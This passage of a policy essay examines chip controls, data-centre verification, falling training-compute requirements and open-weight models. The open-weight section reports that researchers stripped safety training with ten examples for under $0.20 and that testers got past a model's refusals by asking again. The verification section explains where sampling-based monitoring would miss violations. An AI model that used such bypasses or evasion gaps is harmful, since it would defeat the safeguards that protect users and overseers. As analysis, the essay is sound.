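- The chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. Until it is ready, cruder kill switches have to do.
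- Data centres that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and are able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

The project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records should lead to most of the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the owners would then move the chips to licensed sites, which the other country's auditors could visit. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, with no global regulator, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. The checking equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

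These rules apply to companies and mostly involve recording quantities. If Plan A contained only these rules, it would clearly be industrial regulation, though unusually strict, since few industries give a foreign rival the means to shut them down.

### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended the rules after critics called them a "global panopticon". Some of his writing went into Plan A, so he isn't neutral. He mainly compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which costs only $14 for a month's supply despite the controls. That system creates paperwork for doctors and occasional shortages for patients, but he sees no sign that it has made the country less free. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories, owned by bigger companies. He estimates that the chip industry would go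 from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for how annoying its regulation is.

The comparison works well for factories and data centres. Plan A's chip rules have nothing like the pharmacy's record of each patient, because people don't buy H100s for home use. The closest equivalent to the patient is a chatbot user, and other parts of the plan deal with chatbot use.

Alexander also argues that Americans already live with more monitoring than Plan A would add. He cites the export rule of January 2026, which hardly anyone called dystopian even though it requires know-your-customer (KYC) checks and testing of chips by independent laboratories. The example is weaker than it sounds because the rule applies to sales of certain chips to China and Macau, whereas Plan A would also cover an American company buying chips at home.

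His example of banks is better. A bank has a record of where its customer bought a $9.99 sandwich, and will alert the government if the seller is under sanctions. But the example shows only that democracies tolerate routine monitoring of private people. Judged by the four questions, bank monitoring is close to mass surveillance, since it covers nearly everyone and requires no suspicion.

His last example concerns chatbots. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier over messages about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to warn the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. Other labs keep conversations too. Since June, Anthropic has required businesses that use its Claude Fable 5 model to let it store their conversations for 30 days, though it later announced a softer arrangement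 for companies with strict privacy policies.

Companies already read what people write to hosted models, or scan it with software, without any AI ban in place. Alexander thinks Plan A would improve matters because it calls for zero data retention, which means a provider keeps no record of a conversation once it has answered. Critics doubt how much of this protection people would get.

### Who could read the conversations

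The blogger 1a3orn has made the fullest case against Plan A on privacy, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts 1a3orn among the plan's constructive critics. The argument starts from the plan's own forecast that almost the whole economy will come to run on AI, which people will use to manage companies, design products and plan election campaigns. Plan A would put nearly all of that computation in data centres where monitoring equipment can copy the traffic in readable form, and it would end the training of new open-weight models that people could run elsewhere. A government could then read almost anything that mattered. 1a3orn compares this to a law that gives the government access to every file on everyone's computer.

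Zero data retention is the plan's main protection against this, and 1a3orn reports that it comes with worldwide caps. The last column compares each cap with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

| Type of inference | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share if all caps are full | Compared with all AI compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |
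| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | 5 times |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | 5,000 times |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that the provider keeps a random sample of conversations. The plan may be less bad for ordinary users than the percentages suggest, because much of the unprotected computing would run factories and robots, and 100 million H100-equivalents could support many conversations. Still, the cap on full protection is very tight.

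The text of the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* confirms the pattern, though the exact figures come from 1a3orn. The plan sorts inference into three levels of risk. AI that does AI research runs only in specially monitored research data centres. AI that helps to build robots or chip-making equipment, or does research relevant to engineered pandemics, runs elsewhere but must be logged. Everything else, including most chatbots and most legal and medical work, may run with zero data retention. However, only models behind the frontier may have "true" zero data retention, and software still monitors even these for misuse.

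Alexander's summary is therefore too generous. People who want the best model would have to accept that somebody may keep their conversations. Guards would also carry some of these ordinary, low-risk records to the research data centres, where safety researchers could study them.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender argues that a secret project would find it very hard to use lawful expert-level models for its research, because inference monitoring would detect it. That kind of cheating gets easier as more conversations go unrecorded.

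1a3orn's other complaint is that nothing holds governments to their promise on privacy. Plan A has an elaborate system to stop the United States or China from abandoning the limits on compute, in which each could disable the other's chips, but it has no such system for privacy. If Washington or Beijing began storing everyone's conversations, the agreement on compute could continue. A commenter in the same discussion asks why governments would choose Plan A over an otherwise identical plan without the privacy protections.

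One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work reasonably well with far more zero data retention, and even without the ban on open weights. This substantial concession suggests that the tight cap is more a precaution than a necessity. Another defender expects companies in several countries to compete on privacy, since under Plan A they couldn't compete much on their models' abilities. European governments, for instance, would want proof that other countries weren't reading their officials' chats. 1a3orn doubts that foreigners would get the same protection, and trusts small start-ups more than governments to provide it.

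Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab and co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, objected that taps on data-centre networks give the state new means of repression, and that the checks in Plan A exist to catch cheating on the deal, not abuse by governments. The authors replied that the American government can already see what goes on in data centres if it wants to. They think the taps spread power out, because they let the public and other countries see it too.

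Openness is a good defence of monitoring how labs train their models. If the code behind the most powerful models is open to everyone, no president can secretly order a lab to make its model loyal to one person. But this defence works badly for conversations, because people have less privacy when both Washington and Beijing can read their chats than when only Washington can.

The government can't already see everything. As another commenter pointed out to 1a3orn's critics, American authorities can make a company hand over recorded conversations only when they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. They also can't demand a record that nobody kept. A permanent tap would remove both limits unless it were designed to preserve them. In the discussion under the reply to Krier, one of Plan A's authors also accepts that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this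 could be a real drawback.

A strict ban might intrude less on privacy than Plan A. The transparency plan includes an alternative that forbids all AI research needing large amounts of compute. According to the plan, governments could enforce this with declarations of compute and physical inspections, without digital access to the machines. Plan A requires closer monitoring because it allows dangerous research to continue under supervision. Much of 1a3orn's case is therefore about supervised development, and only part of it applies to a ban.

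### Why AI chips are not quite like uranium

Supporters of chip controls often compare them to uranium controls, which few people regard as oppressive. An essay on "draconian" measures that comes up often in this debate rejects the comparison. Its author, an expert on computing for AI, played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls.

Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can guard the uranium without monitoring what people do with the electricity. AI chips are themselves useful for almost everything. The essay concludes that no government can control them as tightly as some people propose without a large intrusion into everyone's privacy and freedom, because no known technique can detect only the dangerous uses and leave the rest private.

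The author thinks some export rules and KYC checks are justified, but objects to control over the world's whole supply of compute. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power, and a permanent dictatorship might be worse than having no future at all. The author thinks creating such a system is especially risky while democracies are weakening.

How far the comparison fails depends again on what the ban forbids. A very large training run is a bit like enriching uranium, because both happen in a few big facilities where inspectors can look for them without following the product to its users. The essay overstates the difference here, since inspectors can learn a good deal from a data centre's size, wiring and pattern of use before they open any customer's file.

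Uranium inspectors don't need to monitor how households use nuclear power, because nobody can turn electricity back into a bomb. But a user can turn the output of a permitted AI model into an autonomous agent. If the ban forbids that, the violation happens when customers use the model, so inspectors would have to check what customers do.

### Checking without reading

Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by inventing checks that show whether a data centre obeys a rule while revealing as little else as possible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Verification is privacy-preserving if the other party also keeps its secrets. As Lawfare explains, a company can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to an outsider that the result is genuine, while the outsider sees only the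 result.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme for inspecting AI training in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the saved weights matched the records. The critic of the uranium comparison had hoped something like this would work, but after months of looking for a suitable mechanism, concluded that there probably wasn't one.

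Later designs try to separate keeping evidence from seeing it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* outlines one that works roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record what goes into and comes out of the AI chips.
2. The data centre keeps the readable record. The inspector gets only a sealed version, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
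3. Later the inspector picks a few records at random.
4. An isolated computer examines them, usually by repeating the computation, and gives an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "matches" or "does not match".

Random checks can be surprisingly sparse if the violation is large. The chance of missing it is:

(1 − share of records that break the rule) ^ number of records checked

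Suppose a data centre handles a billion requests a day, and 1 per cent of them are pieces of a hidden training run. An inspector who examines 300 random records has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those pieces, while the rest of the records stay sealed.

Now suppose the inspector is looking for a single forbidden autonomous agent that makes 1,000 of the billion requests. For the same 95 per cent chance of finding it, the inspector needs about three million records a day, nearly all from people who have done nothing wrong. Repeating the computation won't help much either, because the agent uses the permitted model in the normal way and its results would match perfectly. A person or program has to judge what the requests are for. Verification can therefore make a ban on large training runs compatible with privacy, but it does much less to protect privacy under a ban on agents.

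If the inspector controls the isolated computer, the inspector can trust its answers, but it may leak customers' messages or the lab's methods. Giving control to the data centre makes those secrets safer but the answers less trustworthy. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might avoid this trade-off, but it is extremely slow. In one small experiment, proving that a model had produced a given output took over a million times longer than producing it. At that rate, a data centre that set aside a thousandth of its computing power could prove one output in every billion, and long conversations may need much more computation.

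### What exists in 2026

Nobody had a working system for a whole data centre by mid-2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes work at two companies. Amodo, a hardware firm, was building a pilot system that records network traffic and repeats some of the computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing was running a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies hope governments will want such equipment, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat.

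A pilot is still far from a reliable check. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists standards that would give its author confidence that monitoring could substantially slow hidden training, such as accounting for more than 95 per cent of a data centre's computation, but the author knew of no prototype that met any of them. *Fides*, an open-source software project, reports that Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering needed for Plan A's approach and found only four under active development. The reported grades add up to 18, so the count is slightly off, but most of the work had clearly not started or was behind schedule.

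Forecasts of when it could be ready vary. Alexander, who has recommended grants for this research, expects one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special hardware at each site and a jointly checked data centre to run the private computations. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a natural place to test these forecasts.

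A 2025 technical survey describes six largely independent layers of checks, rather than a single device, for sites with thousands of advanced chips. Some are inside the chips, some are attached to them, and some depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, the others could still expose a violation. Governments could start with the layers that depend on people, because those need no new hardware. Relying on whistleblowers also creates no new record of what customers write, because whistleblowers already see what their employer is doing.

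A government that introduced a ban before the equipment was ready would have to use on-site inspectors, sales records and know-your-customer checks. These are enough to find a large, undisguised training run. For anything subtler, the government would have to either accept missing some violations or let officials read customers' data, and officials might be slow to give up that access.

Better equipment wouldn't entirely remove the danger. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a "versatile platform" that could check whether chips are training or running models, and whether a data centre runs only approved models and scaffolding, for uses that are not on a blacklist. A government could install it to detect secret training and later change the blacklist to look for other uses. The data centre's owner has some protection because both sides must agree on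 what the isolated computer may disclose, but this protects users only while the owner is free to refuse.

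## How long the dependence on scarce compute lasts

Chip registers, licences and data-centre inspections catch a forbidden project only if it needs enough chips for somebody to notice. The fifth premise of the chokepoint argument is that such projects will need that many chips for as long as the ban has to last. Barnett doubted this in 2023 and Aguirre largely conceded the point, but neither had the estimates that researchers have published since.

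### Two trends in opposite directions

The compute needed to train the world's best model keeps rising, while the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's, keeps falling because researchers find better training methods and prepare better data. Discussions of how much compute AI needs often confuse the two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 4.1 times a year in the training budgets of notable models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

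The rising compute requirements of frontier AI limit its development to a few rich companies, but they don't help enforce a ban on a particular capability. A system too dangerous to build in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2032, when a much smaller project could build it.

The two trends also require opposite changes to compute thresholds in law. Epoch AI projects that a fixed threshold, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would cover many models, so a regulator interested only in the frontier would have to keep raising it, whereas a government that bans a capability would have to keep lowering it.

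### How fast the requirement falls

The older standard estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. It covers only pretraining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this rate with a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later.

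Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

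The estimate of k is weak because the researchers had enough data on only three families of models. One family implies a fourfold fall each year and another a twentyfold fall. The full range of uncertainty runs from no progress to a fiftyfold fall each year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and sixtyfold on a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to two-hundredfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the published estimates and estimates tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent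 interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

These figures are high partly because repeating an achievement is easier than making it first. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. If a ban stopped everyone short of the dangerous capability, there would be no model with that capability to distil, so the compute requirement might fall more slowly than these estimates suggest. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, since developers tune their models to do well on them.

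The lowest estimates come from experiments on small models. Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements from 2012 to 2023. An earlier study had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over those years, but at small scale they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as training runs get bigger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

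Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

If gains shrink as runs get smaller, the compute requirement should fall more slowly for smaller forbidden runs. It is hard to say how much more slowly, because MIRI's proposed training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than Patel and Han's largest runs, and Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way from their experiments. A tenfold fall each year is a reasonable central guess for now, but nobody can rule out a twofold one.

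### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that may point to faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

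A lab can lower its loss by using more compute or by using compute better, but only better use reduces the compute needed to build a forbidden system. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI did both at once. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated in that time. The resulting improvement would then be largely a one-off.

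Mowshowitz's reading of the early part of the curve in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) fits this explanation. On this reading, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

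Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output. The loss figures are a reason to take the higher estimates of algorithmic progress more seriously, but nobody can yet convert them into a yearly rate.

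### From yearly rates to dates

If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to fall by a given amount is:

years = ln(total fall) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

At a threefold fall per year, a hundredfold fall takes ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The last two columns of the table start from Grok 4's training run in July 2025. One shows how long until a developer could match Grok 4's capability within MIRI's cap. The other shows how long until 16 H100s, MIRI's limit for unregistered clusters, could train an equally capable model in 90 days.

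| Yearly fall | Hundredfold fall | From 5×10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 160,000 H100s to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 9.0 years | 13.3 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained under MIRI's cap by early 2028 and on an unregistered cluster by mid-2029. If it falls twofold a year, those dates are 2034 and 2038. Grok 4 is not what a ban would aim to prevent, however. If the dangerous capability needs a hundred times more compute than Grok 4 did, each date would be two years later at the tenfold rate and about 6.6 years later at the twofold rate.

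Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If the compute needed also falls threefold a year, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of chips for a training run like Grok 4's would fall from $5.5 billion to $55 million in about 3.4 years.

A ban would change these rates, but the direction is not obvious. It would stop the large experiments that reveal which methods work at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that is only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small runs might never discover the larger gain.

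On the other hand, a limit on compute gives an advantage to anyone who can do more with less of it. Anthropic has raised a similar problem with OpenAI's idea of limiting pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises the concern that labs would put more effort into other kinds of training and use the waiting time to find better methods. Permitted AI models could also help find them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's work that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than Davidson had expected.

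A sudden breakthrough would make any smooth projection useless. One commenter under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* considers such a breakthrough unlikely, because radical improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare.

### Capability from inference

A cap on training also does not limit what a model gains from running longer when it works on a user's problem. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out this stage. A cap that counts all training FLOP would include reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model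 does after training.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress sped up around the time developers began using more inference and reinforcement learning. Both changes happened together, so their effects are hard to separate. One of the four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

For enforcement, people matching a dangerous model's abilities by running a weaker model for longer is a less serious problem than the fall in compute needed for training. Training a dangerous model takes a large cluster once, but running a weaker one for longer takes extra compute for every task, which often has to be rented from a cloud provider that can refuse.

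That protection weakens as inference gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studies the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes its estimate that better algorithms account for about a threefold improvement a year. On Aguirre's upper estimate, o3's attempt at one puzzle could occupy a single H100 for four months. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the same attempt would take about 13 days.

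The supply of inference is growing quickly too. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent gains have mostly not come from developers spending ever more on inference. If so, the gains will probably last even if spending stops growing, and a ban that controls only training will miss more of those gains each year.

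### Dispersed training and home computers

Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that the largest successful training run spread across distant sites had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Even that run used specialised AI chips, so a sufficiently detailed chip register would have listed its operators.

If Grok 4 marks the frontier, a dispersed training run at a thousandth of the frontier uses 5×10²³ FLOP. That is reassuring for a ban with Aguirre's cap, which is 2,000 times higher, but not for one with MIRI's limits, because it is half of MIRI's cap for a new model and five times its limit for further training of an existing one. Even if dispersed runs never got bigger, one could match Grok 4 once the compute needed to do so had fallen a thousandfold. That would take about ten years if the requirement fell twofold a year, six years at threefold and three at tenfold.

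Consumer devices are much further from being useful. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Astral Codex Ten argues that no government could organise this secretly. Small chips also have too little memory and exchange data too slowly, so they are far less useful than their raw speed suggests.

Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as the main risk and calls for action if production seems likely to reach about twice its present level. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, barring an AI-driven economic boom. But halving the compute a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of devices, and if that compute falls threefold a year, it halves in less than eight months. After a hundredfold fall in compute, the same model would need between one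 in 2,000 and one in 1,000 devices.

The estimate is therefore reassuring only if software progress also slows, which Plan A calls for from about 2030. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that the plan assumes ten years before computing that nobody can track becomes feasible. Without a pause in software progress, that period would probably be shorter.

### Chinese chips and diverted chips

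China's chip production is small compared with Nvidia's, but that matters more for an economic race than for a ban. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, enough for five training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Even if a memory shortage cut that to 1 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, the remaining 230,000 would be enough for one such run. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls threefold each year, about 6,000 H100s would be enough by mid-2028.

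*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives China 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, the United States 75 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. On either estimate, China has enough chips to break a ban on its own. Western control of suppliers can limit the number of large projects in China, but only China's government can ensure that there are none.

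Smuggled and diverted chips create a similar problem on a smaller scale. On the median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could support four training runs like Grok 4's at once. If the compute needed for the same result fell threefold each year, those chips could support 37 equivalent runs after two years. Chips wear out, but over a few years better methods more than make up for the losses, so the stock becomes more dangerous even if smuggling stops completely.

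Plan A expects governments to trace 98.5 per cent of the world's chips. If they did, the missing 1.5 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would be less of a threat scattered among thousands of owners than in one warehouse, but a register can't show which is the case.

### What it costs to keep up

The most direct response is to lower the threshold as the compute requirement falls. Suppose a government starts by registering clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, which had roughly 60 owners at the end of 2025. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the government would have to register clusters of 100 after 4.2 years and clusters of 16 after another 1.7. By the same ownership estimates, registration would then cover about 5,000 owners at the first step and 33,000 at the second. After another 2.5 years, the threshold would be a single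 H100.

At first the rules restrict companies, which have to fill in forms and admit inspectors. Then they reach universities and small firms, and eventually individuals with a powerful computer at home. A government that keeps lowering the threshold will therefore end up with something like the surveillance that supplier control was meant to avoid. If the threshold fell tenfold a year, it would go from 10,000 chips to 16 in less than three years.

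A government could instead try to slow the fall by restricting research on efficiency. This would intrude least on chip owners' privacy but, as Barnett warned, most on freedom of speech. Patel and Han's results suggest that the restrictions would also have to cover data. Choosing and cleaning text from the web is ordinary work in many fields, and it would be hard to write a law that restricts only the part that makes AI training cheaper.

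Plan A has a milder version, described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, in which companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. This protects the freedom to publish but also gives anyone who secretly breaks the rules a collection of forbidden methods ready for use. Keeping the algorithms secret would prevent that, but it would also close off a whole field of science.

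Redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI would not require monitoring their owners. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would combine this, if necessary, with a cap-and-trade system in which makers of ordinary chips need tradable permits. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop or have to give up an old one, although new ones might cost more for a while.

Nearly everyone would lose some liberty, because owners could no longer run whatever software they liked on their own machines. The loss would be small for most people and largest for students and hobbyists who train small models. The redesign would not change devices already sold, so a government would have to start years before home computers became a threat.

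Finally, a government can accept that the controls will weaken and use them to gain time. Aguirre defends compute limits on these grounds, and the AI Futures Project also presents Plan A as a delay. This option restricts liberty the least, because the government can leave people who own small amounts of compute alone. But officials may extend their temporary powers when the time runs out.

If chips accumulate during a delay, AI research could accelerate faster once the delay ends. Plan A would hold back software while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought, a research group, compares this to stacking dry wood beside a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the acceleration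 would be 25 times faster than if there had been no deal, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A ban that capped training but let companies keep building data centres for other uses would have the same problem.

Forethought leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chips and chip factories while software improves slowly. That would restrict a few manufacturers and leave researchers free to work, though it would burden everyone who wanted more computing power. Its main weakness is that better software, unlike a chip factory, can leak to secret projects. Forethought suggests tighter security, which would make research more secretive, and a preference for methods that work only at large scale, which would favour organisations that already own many chips.

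A government can delay a dangerous capability for longer if it is willing to police smaller clusters. Suppose the capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train when the ban begins, and the government is unwilling to register clusters below 1,000 H100s. If the compute required falls twofold a year, it would take about eight years before an unregistered cluster just under that limit could train the forbidden model in 90 days. The delay would be about five years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and two and a half if it falls tenfold.

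## Open-weight models and the loss of a gatekeeper

Limits on training don't delay the use of a model that has already been published, because anyone can download the weights without training a model themselves. A lab that publishes a model's weights also permanently gives up its role as a gatekeeper.

### What a developer gives up

An American order in June 2026 showed how quickly an owner can shut off a hosted model. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that the company needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using the models.

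According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, choose its users, improve the safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. The developer can publish a safer version, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees anyone will adopt it. People who want to exploit the old version's weaknesses have reason to keep it.

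Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse certain requests, but these safeguards are weak too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

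The $0.20 attack also worked on a closed OpenAI model, through a service that lets customers train it further. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. That is true, but a company that sells further training can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account and repair the model, none of which it can do once the customer has the weights.

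### Four points of control

People who talk about banning open models may have any of four measures in mind.

| Point of control | Who can refuse | What gets past it | Requires searching private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Chip sellers, cloud providers, a licensing authority | Every model that already exists | No |
| Releasing the weights | The lab | Releases in other countries, stolen weights | No |
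| Hosting | Download sites, cloud providers | Foreign hosts, copies that people pass on directly | No |
| Copies already held | Only the holder | Copies that a search misses | Yes |

Hosting a model can mean storing its weights for people to download or renting out the chips to run it. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban could reach both services, since most users download weights from Hugging Face or run the model on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers. It likens the objection that only criminals would then have dangerous models to the one made against gun laws, which hasn't stopped governments from banning guns.

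The comparison is fair for ordinary users, who will mostly choose a lawful model that works over a forbidden one that is hard to find. It is weaker for determined offenders, because they have to buy each gun but can copy a model as many times as they like. Hosts in other countries may also ignore an American order.

A government would need to look inside private machines only to control copies that people already have. This would be mass surveillance only if officials scanned everybody's devices for forbidden weights instead of searching those of particular suspects. A government could avoid that by leaving the copies alone and punishing what people do with them, but it would then detect misuse only after the fact.

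### The leading open models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. American companies also publish open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, but these are smaller and less capable than the companies' hosted models.

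Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, released the weights on 27 July, and came within one generation of the American frontier.

Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi in late October and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Limiting a model before release is the one safety decision an open developer can still make. If the developer does this by training the model to refuse, users can easily remove the limit. Leaving dangerous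 material out of the training data would probably last longer, because users would have to train the model on that material themselves.

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. The table gives recent estimates, including several from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the test measures | Source and date | Lag of the best open models |
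|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

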